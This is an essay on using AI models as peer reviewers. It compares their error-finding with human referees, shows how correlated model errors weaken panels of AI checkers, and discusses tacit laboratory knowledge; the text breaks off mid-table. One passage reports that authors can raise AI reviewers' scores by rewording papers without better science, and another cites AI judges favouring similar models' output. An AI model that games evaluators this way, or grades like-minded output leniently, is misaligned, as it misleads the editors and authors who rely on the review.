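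In 37 comments, a scientist pointed out that the model had reported a gap that did not exist. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction, with an equation, over several lines of its methods. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to how the models handle long material. When a model has read more than it can process at once, it writes a summary and works from that, which loses details. Tired human referees make the same kind of mistake, though for a different reason. The other common complaints were that the three models repeated one another and that their reviews were long and vague.

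Another 132 comments praised the models, mostly for doing work that people find tedious, such as checking statistical assumptions, comparing the abstract with the results, and reading the code. In a paper about using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that the formula in the text did not clearly match the algorithm or the program. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The specialist who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly because it took too long.

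People and models find partly different problems. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review, and 82 per cent of those were correct. The three models together commented on 83 per cent of the places where human reviewers had found fault, but made only 46 per cent of the reviewers' specific criticisms. The models' criticisms also overlap with one another much more than people's do. An editor who replaced the human panel with three models would lose about half of its specific objections, while adding a model to the panel would bring in some valid ones that no reviewer had thought of.

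### Which review people prefer

Other studies asked people to compare whole reviews. At AAAI-26, each paper in the first round of full review received at least two human reviews and a clearly identified AI review, which gave no score or recommendation. Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate the reviews on nine criteria, on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that people had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49). Respondents also rated them more thorough. The AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

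This matches Kim and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers notice more than good human reviewers but are also wrong more often. The most common criticism in written comments was that AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, which fits the system's low score for planted errors of significance. Of the committee members who answered, 47 per cent thought the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to find, and 49 per cent thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

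The survey drew a large number of responses (5,834), but answering was voluntary. The conference had more than 28,000 committee members besides its authors, so people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Only 575 of the 3,075 responses from authors were about AI reviews. Authors may also have preferred AI reviews because the AI could not recommend rejecting their papers. That can't be the whole explanation, since authors found the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected. The people who built the system also wrote the report on it.

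King and Worthington compared AI with much better human reviews than most journals get. They direct research at a Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics well to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated their review as high or very high quality. King and Worthington took all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, with their 134 human reviews, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper twice. It first had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, then a purpose-built prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

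GPT-5.5, from a rival company, was the main judge. According to Times Higher Education, it preferred the AI review in every pair, and AI had the higher average rating in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and communication. Language models tend to rate text by other language models more highly, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They report that AI won however they analysed the data. They had expected people to win in some areas, and King said he had thought the study would justify human reviewing, on which rapidPeer depends.

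GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the two reviews without seeing the paper, so it could not tell whether either review was right. King and Worthington checked this by comparing the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. The AI reviews contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models they tested, which may be enough to explain the difference. This kind of check would also miss the most common AI weakness that Kim and colleagues found. For example, the complaint about the CERN paper would count as correct because the details were missing, and only a physicist would know that this didn't matter.

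Human judges played a small part in the study. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews and preferred the AI review in 87 per cent of comparisons. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 out of 30, a large majority but for only ten papers. King and Worthington also did not measure whether papers improved more after an AI review, or what would happen to a field that switched to AI reviewing. And rapidPeer tells its reviewers to be helpful and comprehensive, and not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. The study is therefore good evidence about advice to authors but weaker evidence about who would catch a false result. Musgrave thinks the paper is interesting but overclaimed. When he gave it to Claude Opus 5.5 with King and Worthington's prompt, the model recommended major revisions.

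### Why some comparisons favour people

King and Worthington describe two comparisons from 2026 with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues studied 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human reviews on five of seven criteria.

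One explanation is that older models were worse. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting clinical trials. The models were good at recognising properly reported items, but they could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in the method. Less than a year later, Rust's team found that some models caught nearly every flaw planted in trial reports. The tasks differed, but the change is so large that better models probably explain part of it.

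The models' age doesn't explain all the differences, though. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had five models review five submissions to the BMJ. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are much older than any that Kim and colleagues used. An experienced editor rated the models' 25 reviews and 10 human ones on a five-point scale. The models averaged 4.1 and the people 2.7 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and 3.7 and 1.8 for useful comments on the writing, tables and figures. These are preliminary results from one editor and five papers, and the full study will cover 200 submissions to four journals. But they do show that even old models could write reviews that an editor rated highly.

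Newer models don't always do better either. Kim and colleagues used their data to build a benchmark that measures what share of an AI reviewer's criticisms are fully useful and what share of people's useful criticisms it also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 was more cautious, so a larger share of its criticisms were useful, but it made fewer of the points people had made. The second measure gives no credit for real flaws that people missed, so a model could become a better checker without its score rising much.

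Prompts clearly matter for detailed criticism. In the AAAI-26 test, the staged system found 64 per cent of the errors, while a single prompt found 43 per cent. Prompts seem to matter less for overall ratings. *Just Ask the Model*, a study of social science research, found that a single prompt with a fixed marking scheme produced ratings about as good as those of an additional expert. However, the model's scores clustered towards the middle of the scale, and its coverage of the experts' criticisms was uneven.

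The disagreement probably has more to do with what each study measured than with its subject, since the *BMJ Open* and cardiology studies both dealt with medical papers. The editors at the cardiology journal rated the quality of reviews, while Rajakumar and colleagues looked at how detailed and varied the reviewers' points were. People tend to do well on variety because two referees of the same paper seldom make the same criticism. An editor can prefer a model's review to any single human report even if the model's covers a narrower range of problems than several people's reports would together.

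### Errors that authors can confirm

Authors are well placed to say whether an error is real, because they know their own work and have reason to dispute a false report. In 2026, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool, an AI system that looks for problems in a draft before submission, to authors at the STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning) conferences. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports a survey of 733 researchers who submitted to ICML, in which 35 per cent said the tool had found errors in their manuscripts and 31 per cent said they ran additional experiments because of its feedback.

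These figures are hard to compare with human checking, because nobody knows how many errors a careful colleague would have found in the same drafts. Users who liked the tool may also have been more willing to answer. The 65 per cent who did not report an error include authors whose papers had none, authors whose errors the tool missed, and perhaps some who did not believe the tool. Still, for about a third of these authors, the tool found something they had overlooked in a paper they were about to submit.

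AI also finds errors in papers that people have already reviewed. A team led from Stanford University used an AI tool to search accepted NeurIPS papers for objective errors, such as mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures. According to Qazinform, it found an average of 3.8 per paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Some of these may be false alarms, and the rise may partly reflect longer papers. But even if half the errors reported in the 2025 papers were false alarms, reviewers would still have missed an average of about three per paper.

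### Claims that turn out to be false

None of these comparisons shows whether AI or people are better at identifying claims that later prove false. The scientists working for Kim and colleagues judged whether each criticism was correct, but nobody repeated the experiments in the 82 papers. All of the papers were eventually published, so the study includes none that reviewers stopped. Finding errors is also different from finding false conclusions, because a paper can have a wrong number in a table and still be right about its main finding, or have no visible mistakes and report a result that arose by chance.

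SAI Labs had AI agents extract the main claims from 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation in 2026, download the materials and rerun the experiments where they could. According to Qazinform, 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims, and the agents reproduced more than two of the claims in only 34 of them. In eight papers, they reproduced more than 80 per cent. An agent may fail to reproduce a true claim because the authors left out a file or the agent made a mistake, so most of the remaining claims may still be true. A successful reproduction is more informative than a failed one, but it shows only that the code gives the reported result.

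Sometimes a model's predictions expose a false claim. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using a model to predict the boiling points of molecules when he noticed that its predictions kept conflicting with a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found that some of the database's figures came from inaccurate measurements made a century ago. Many chemists had used the database without noticing the errors. The model's predictions only showed Pios where to look, and he needed the old papers to find out whether the model or the database was right.

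Errors that led journals to correct or retract papers offer a more systematic test. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 such papers and asked language models to find the errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them, and only 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error. Today's models would surely do better, given the results on planted errors. The gap between the two kinds of test still matters, because someone who plants an error knows its type and has to make it findable, while a real error has usually escaped the authors and the referees.

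Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi (2020) trained a machine-learning model to predict which findings would replicate, using the text of papers that other scientists had tried to replicate. On papers it had not seen, it was correct 65 to 78 per cent of the time, about as well as prediction markets. Because the model learned what papers that fail to replicate tend to look like, it could flag a paper to an editor without identifying any flaw in it, which would leave the author with little to respond to.

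Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed neuroscientists and language models pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models chose correctly 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. This suggests that models have a better sense of which results are likely, which would help them to spot implausible claims. But it could also lead them to doubt surprising discoveries, and the test treats published results as true, though many are not.

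A better test would ask referees and models to estimate the chance that a study will replicate while the replication is still under way, because a model may have read the outcome of an older replication during training. The test would also have to score the probabilities and not only the verdicts, because a checker who predicted failure every time would have been right about almost two-thirds of the Open Science Collaboration's 100 psychology replications.

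## Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes together

Journals ask several referees to read a paper because one may notice what another overlooks. In most recent comparisons, AI reviewers have found more errors than people, but these comparisons mainly score reviewers one at a time. If a journal replaced three referees with three models, it would also matter whether the models overlooked the same things.

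### What a shared mistake costs

Three independent checkers who each miss a flaw with probability *p* all miss it with probability *p*³. To allow for shared mistakes, suppose that with probability *c* the three share one fate, so that either all of them see the flaw or none does, and that otherwise they work independently. All three then miss it with probability

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*³

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. One AI checker misses 30 per cent of flaws, and 80 per cent of the time a single random draw decides whether all the AI checkers catch or miss a flaw. One person misses 50 per cent of flaws, and a single draw decides the result for all the people 10 per cent of the time. The AI checkers' misses are independent of the people's.

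| Panel | Calculation | Flaws that the whole panel misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI checkers | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3³ | 24.5% |
| Three people | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5³ | 16.3% |
| One AI checker and one person | 0.3 × 0.5 | 15% |
| One AI checker and two people | 0.3 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5²) | 8.3% |

One AI checker is better than one person, but three AI checkers are worse than three people because the second and third AI checkers add very little. One person working with one AI checker does slightly better than three people. The three AI checkers would beat the three people if they were bound to be all right or all wrong together less than about half the time.

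The answer depends even more on how good the AI is. The best model in the test by Rust's team missed only 4 per cent of the errors planted in medical papers. On errors like those, one model alone would do much better than the three people in the table. Adding two more AI checkers would cut the share missed from 4 to 3.2 per cent, while adding two people would cut it to 1.1 per cent. So correlated errors are a reason to add a person to an AI checker rather than another AI, but they don't show that people check better than AI. The calculation also assumes that the editor acts on any flaw any checker reports, so it leaves out false alarms, which increase with every checker.

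### Criticisms that reviewers share

Kim and colleagues, in their study of reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, also measured how often reviewers agreed. They compared each reviewer's criticisms with those of every other reviewer of the same paper, a total of 65,704 pairs. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A complaint that a figure lacked error bars didn't match a complaint that its colours were hard to read. A language model decided which pairs matched, after agreeing with people on 92.7 per cent of a test sample.

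When both reviewers were AI, about 21 per cent of the pairs of criticisms matched, compared with about 3 per cent when both were people and 5 per cent when one was a person and the other an AI. Part of the gap comes from the length of the reviews. Two lists of four criticisms that share half their points match in 2 of 16 pairs (12.5 per cent), while two lists of eight that share half match in 4 of 64 (6.3 per cent). The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones nearly nine, so length might explain a factor of two in the sixfold gap, which would still leave the AI reviewers about three times as alike as the people.

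On average, a single AI reviewer made 27.1 per cent of the criticisms a human reviewer had made, about the same as the 25.8 per cent made by a second human. Kim and colleagues conclude that a journal would lose little variety by replacing one referee with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) also reports that, for papers on microbes and cancer, models tended to name the same limitations as one another, whereas experts named different, complementary ones. However, a single model's list tended to combine points from several experts, so it covered a wider range of limitations than the model's similarity to other models might suggest.

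Checkers who make the same criticisms don't necessarily miss the same flaws. Suppose a paper has ten flaws. Two models each find the same eight, while two people each find two, all different. The models overlap completely but together miss only two flaws, while the people miss six. Good checkers looking for the same errors ought to overlap. And two referees could write entirely different reports without either noticing that the data were invented. The figure of 21 per cent therefore can't be used in place of *c*.

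Overlap does measure how much an author or editor learns from another review, and at some conferences that is falling. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to extract the problems raised in real reviews and count how many appeared in more than one review of the same paper. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, the overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent for 2027. A third review still added 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12, so a third reviewer is still well worth having.

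Reviewers' use of AI is probably one cause of the rising overlap between reviews. Gusev ran an AI-text detector on the reviews and found that two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones, by 4.5 percentage points in the latest two years. Similar wording explains little of this, since having a model rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves, which a detector would miss. An editor who invites three reviewers may therefore unknowingly receive two reviews that come largely from the same model.

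### Errors that every model misses

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured shared misses directly by planting errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics, and giving them to six language models. The models all used the same reviewing software, which reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. Individually, they found between 33.0 and 71.6 per cent of the errors. All six missed the same 16.7 per cent, compared with about 0.7 per cent if they had missed errors independently.

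That is strong evidence that the models' misses are correlated, but some of the errors may not have been real. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Those seven are 17.5 per cent of a small sample, about the same as the share of errors that every model missed. Other errors were probably hard for people and AI alike. People did not take this test, so we can't tell from it how often three referees would miss the same error.

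Litvak (2026) ran a similar test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, using 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, so the gain here came from combining different models. However, the systems in the main comparison produced about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right. An editor would have to read several hundred comments on each paper to benefit from them all.

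The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this. An experienced referee expects certain statements and may notice when one is missing, but many human referees would probably have missed this one too.

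Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared mistakes on a simpler task. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges the panel was worth:

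effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. The nine models had a correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time, so an editor should not treat a unanimous verdict as close to certain. Ten people drawn from the 100 were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions.

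The comparison is biased towards people, because people decided what counted as right. If the models agreed on a better reading of a sentence than most people chose, Kohli's method would count it as a shared error. The models were also mostly from 2024 and 2025, and choosing between three answers is very different from reading a paper. Kohli's panel voted, so a single good judge could be outvoted, whereas editors need only one reviewer to point out a real flaw. That is probably why pooling helped so much more in the tests with planted errors.

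Better models may not make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so a journal could still gain by switching to a better model.

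### Scientific monocultures

The worry that AI will make scientists think alike predates most of this evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) examined how scientists hoped to use AI, including as an "Arbiter" that would screen manuscripts, write reviews and predict which findings would replicate. They warned of two kinds of scientific monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI and neglect the rest. In a monoculture of knowers, one standpoint replaces many, because a model carries the assumptions of its developers and its training data. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compared this to planting a single crop, which raises yields but means one disease can kill every plant.

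Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists might not notice either monoculture. Scientists might believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test, or that AI is objective because it has no standpoint. They add that better technology would not solve the problem, since scientists would trust a more convincing system more.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, provides evidence about the monoculture of knowing. They trained a language model to recognise research that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as other scientists, received nearly five times as many citations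 and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in engagement between scientists. Using AI may therefore help a scientist's career but narrow the field as a whole.

Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing to machine learning's need for plenty of data and a number to optimise, which moves researchers who use it towards problems that have both. For example, a group designing a battery material would find it easier to have a model maximise conductivity than assess whether the material could be manufactured or recycled.

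The study supports Messeri and Crockett only in part. According to Physics World, it covers papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, so most of the AI in it predates language models. The fall is modest, at less than 5 per cent, and scientists who adopt AI may already have been working on popular topics. The study also concerns what scientists study, not how they check one another's claims.

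Bisht and colleagues tested whether language models produce similar ideas. They gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers, about half on AI for materials science and half from *PLOS Biology*, and asked for new hypotheses to extend the work. They then scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models scored 0.64, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. For the biology papers, the scores were 0.69 and 0.76.

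Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct ideas the answers contained. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas about a materials paper, while one hypothesis from each of ten models amounted to 3.6. For biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. The absolute similarity scores mean little, because hypotheses about the same paper will always resemble each other. The models were also compared only with one another, so we don't know how many distinct ideas ten scientists would have produced. Still, the experiment shows that asking another company's model yields only slightly more distinct ideas than asking the same model again.

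Bisht and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training. Models learn from the same published literature, and developers then adjust them towards answers that human raters prefer, which tends to favour familiar answers. Bisht and colleagues worry that several models asked which lithium conductors to make next would all suggest the well-known families. If a referee used one of those models to judge a paper on a material from an unfamiliar family, the same bias could count against the paper.

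The worry that AI will create a monoculture of knowers is better supported for reviewing than for science in general. AI reviewers resemble each other more than human reviewers do, and Gusev found that real reviews are becoming more alike. But a monoculture appears only when AI replaces other points of view. A journal that adds one AI reviewer to three people gains a point of view. The danger is that each of the three referees separately decides to use a model, and the panel ends up with three models.

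### Making AI checkers differ

The simplest ways to make AI checkers' errors less alike don't seem to work well. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and raised the setting that makes answers more random, but the panel was still worth about 2.2 judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Choosing only the best model from each company did not help either, and in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the models came from different companies.

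More elaborate designs do better. *ScholarPeer* (2026) uses several AI agents to search the literature and question the paper, so each run takes a slightly different route. It scored 0.31 on a measure of how much the reviews of a paper differ, compared with 0.43 for human committees and only 0.01 to 0.02 for models that had received extra training on reviews. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that combining permissive and critical AI reviewers reduced the bias of each. Neither result shows that the systems miss different flaws, and random complaints would also score well on variety.

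Training data matters too. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that training a model on reviews written by other models narrowed its range of ratings and made its reviews more alike. A model trained this way once was more susceptible to these effects the next time. If conferences publish more and more AI-written reviews and developers train new reviewers on them, this problem could keep getting worse. Developers can avoid it by training on human-written reviews, though they would have to work out which ones those are. The experiments covered two rounds of training with one family of models.

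Giving checkers different evidence seems more promising than asking them for different opinions. A program that reruns a paper's code may fail because a file is missing, while a model that reads the text may fail because the text is misleading. These failures have little to do with each other, even if the same language model does both checks. A replication in another laboratory is even more independent but far more expensive.

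### The mistakes people share

The other reply is that human reviewers are not independent either. They read the same textbooks, follow the same fashions and admire the same people. Adding more reviewers doesn't remove a prejudice they all share, such as a preference for famous authors.

In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers believed no crystal could have. Bisht and colleagues say that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the result. But the story better illustrates that shared training can mislead people, just as it might have misled a model. Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the result for several years before scientists accepted that such "quasicrystals" exist, and he won the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

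The illustrative figure of 10 per cent for people may therefore be too low. If people's results were tied together half the time, so that all of them caught a flaw or all missed it, three people would miss 31 per cent of flaws, more than the three AI checkers. The panel of one AI and two people would miss 11 per cent, still the fewest of the three panels. This advantage depends on the AI's misses being independent of the people's, which is doubtful for flaws that are hard for everyone. Independence is more plausible for mistakes caused by people's tiredness or the AI's ignorance of a field's customs.

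The best panel therefore depends on how often human referees miss the same real flaws, which nobody seems to have measured. An experimenter could measure this by giving several referees and several models the same planted errors and recording which errors each one missed. The BMJ's tests with planted errors contain some of the human data needed, since hundreds of reviewers read the same papers.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

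Authors and reviewers now use the same models, which creates another kind of shared mistake. If an author asks a model to look for errors before submission and corrects everything it finds, the remaining flaws are the ones it missed. If the journal then uses the same model, it will probably miss them again, as Litvak's repeated runs suggest, and the journal's review will look reassuring but add almost nothing. A human referee, or a very different model, would be more useful on a paper that an AI has already checked.

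AI reviewers may also favour papers that sound like their own writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a simulation of research and review in which AI reviewers gave significantly higher scores to papers by language models than to papers by people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges prefer the output of models similar to themselves. If so, a reviewer from the same company as the author's writing assistant might be the most lenient.

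Evidence from real conferences is more ambiguous. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviewers who had used AI gave higher scores than other reviewers, by 0.25 points for papers that people had written and 0.63 points for papers written with AI. The larger gap could reflect favouritism, but it could also arise because reviewers who used AI gave middling scores more often. Avoiding extreme scores raises the scores of weak papers most, whoever wrote them, and papers written with AI scored lower overall. A better test would compare two versions of the same paper with the same scientific content, one in the author's words and one in the model's.

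### One tool for many journals

Even a varied market in AI reviewers would not help if most journals bought the same one. Litvak mentions that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed with the company Refine.ink to add its assessments to the submission process at their journals. The tool is a reasonable choice, because in Litvak's test it found the most errors that the other systems missed. But it was among the weakest at finding problems of causal inference, the question of whether one thing causes another, which is central to much of economics. The test used psychology papers, and the company may have improved the tool since, but if the weakness remained, it would affect every journal that used the tool.

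Shared mistakes among AI referees would also affect authors. When referees differ, an author can send a good paper that an unsympathetic panel rejected to another journal, where it may do better. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, with 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20 per cent of applicants were rejected everywhere. Some of them may have been unsuitable, and a journal system that consistently stopped bad papers would be an improvement. But it would harm authors of good papers of a kind that the models undervalue, because resubmitting would no longer help.

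Models from different companies do differ in some respects. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), a study of 300 ICLR submissions, found that Google's Gemini gave more favourable ratings than the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that models from the same company made slightly more similar errors than models from different companies. Journals would therefore gain something by using models from several companies, but less than by keeping some reviewers who use no model.

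### Influencing the reviewers

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. They also found that authors can get better scores from AI reviewers by changing how they write a paper, without improving the science, as *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports too. Something that influences one AI reviewer might therefore influence others, so several favourable AI reviews would give an editor less reassurance than they appeared to. Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews.

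People can corrupt reviewing as well. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described groups of authors who arranged to review one another's conference papers and recommend them. Such collusion requires several people to trust each other, and any of them might reveal it. It also helps only the members' own papers, whereas any author who learns of a weakness in a widely used AI reviewer can exploit it. But an editor can test an AI reviewer for such weaknesses before adopting it, and a developer can fix a weakness for every journal that uses the reviewer. Journals have no comparable test for collusion, and usually have to wait for a suspicious pattern or for someone inside the group to speak up.

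## What laboratory work and membership of a field add to judgment

The case for keeping some referees who use no model is stronger if those referees have knowledge that models lack. Models are trained on far more papers than any person has read, so this knowledge would have to come from something other than reading. Many scientists think it comes from working in a laboratory and belonging to a field.

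### Knowledge that papers leave out

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had long worked as a chemist, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Bisht and colleagues apply this idea to laboratories. An experienced laboratory scientist may distrust results for being too tidy, or sense that a curve has an odd shape, without being able to explain fully why. Because nobody can publish such knowledge, no model can learn it from publications.

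In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of skill spreads by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser. The design was public, but he found that nobody had built a working laser from written instructions alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had one, and some who had such contact still failed. The builders often didn't know which details mattered. For example, the laser worked only if one electrical lead was short, and some successful builders had made it short by luck.

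Collins found something similar among physicists who measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. A Moscow group had reported remarkably long times, which groups elsewhere could not reproduce for about 20 years. A Glasgow group reproduced them in 1999, after working alongside Russian colleagues.

These cases suggest why a specialist may read a paper better than a model. A methods section is a summary for people who already have the laboratory skills. They can imagine doing the experiment, so they can guess where the sample might have picked up water or which step the authors probably found difficult. A reader without those skills can only compare the paper with other papers, and reading more of them won't help if they all leave out the same things.

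This argument could mean that a checker needs a body, or only that a checker needs knowledge that people with laboratory experience have recorded poorly or not at all. Another study by Collins counts against the need for a body, or at least for practice. He had never done gravitational-wave physics, but after years of talking to physicists who look for the waves, he answered a set of technical questions about their field. In 2006 nine specialists compared his answers with a physicist's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two took Collins for the physicist. He had learned to talk like a member of the field, though answering questions is easier than refereeing a paper.

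The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker argues in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AI's outputs lack the "embodied creative act" behind a scientist's theory. Walker also sees peer review as a debate in which scientists work out together how to present new findings, not only as fact-checking. This may be a good reason to keep people in the debate. But Walker adds that whatever exists in only one mind and cannot be shared cannot become scientific knowledge. So a referee's hunch that a curve looks wrong is a good reason to ask for another measurement, but the editor needs a reason that other people can check before rejecting the paper.

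### What a chemist sees in a conductivity measurement

The imaginary lithium conductor had a resistance of 40 ohms, which gave a conductivity of about 5 mS/cm. Bisht and colleagues, whose main example is also solid battery electrolytes, point out that an impedance spectrum is unlabelled. The pellet consists of many small grains pressed together, and ions meet resistance inside the grains, at the boundaries between them and at the electrode contacts. These contributions tend to appear at different frequencies, but they can overlap, and the chemist has to decide which part of the curve comes from which source.

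The decision can change the result a great deal, even though the spectrum stays the same:

| How the chemist divides the 40 ohms | Resistance used | Conductivity |
|---|---|---|
| All of it comes from the pellet | 40 ohms | 5.0 mS/cm |
| The contacts add 10 ohms | 30 ohms | 6.6 mS/cm |
| Grain boundaries add 30 ohms, and the paper reports only the grains | 10 ohms | 19.9 mS/cm |

A theorist who has calculated how ions move through a perfect crystal should compare the result with the conductivity of the grains alone. A battery maker needs the figure that includes the boundaries between grains, because ions in a battery have to cross them. An experienced chemist would ask which figure a paper reports and when the authors measured the pellet's thickness. If the pellet was 1.2 mm thick before the final pressing and 1 mm thick during the test, using the earlier thickness would overstate the conductivity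 by 20 per cent.

Bisht and colleagues mention other things that chemists know and papers omit. Some recipes for garnet-type conductors regularly produce unwanted compounds that the published instructions don't mention. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and given up on it without publishing that. A referee who knows about those failures will want stronger evidence from a paper reporting success, whereas a model that has read the entire published literature may see nothing unusual.

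A chemist knows about unpublished failures that an AI model doesn't, and perhaps has a better sense of which question to ask about a particular curve. Textbooks explain contacts, grain boundaries and thickness, and a model can generate questions about those too.

### The robot laboratory and its critics

The clearest test of what specialists add came from A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. The resulting pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with the expected one and changes the recipe if the intended compound has not formed. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

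Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the published patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and several problems with some of them.

| Problem | Compounds affected | Example |
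|---|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the pattern very badly | 18 | A potassium manganese oxide whose fit misses major peaks |
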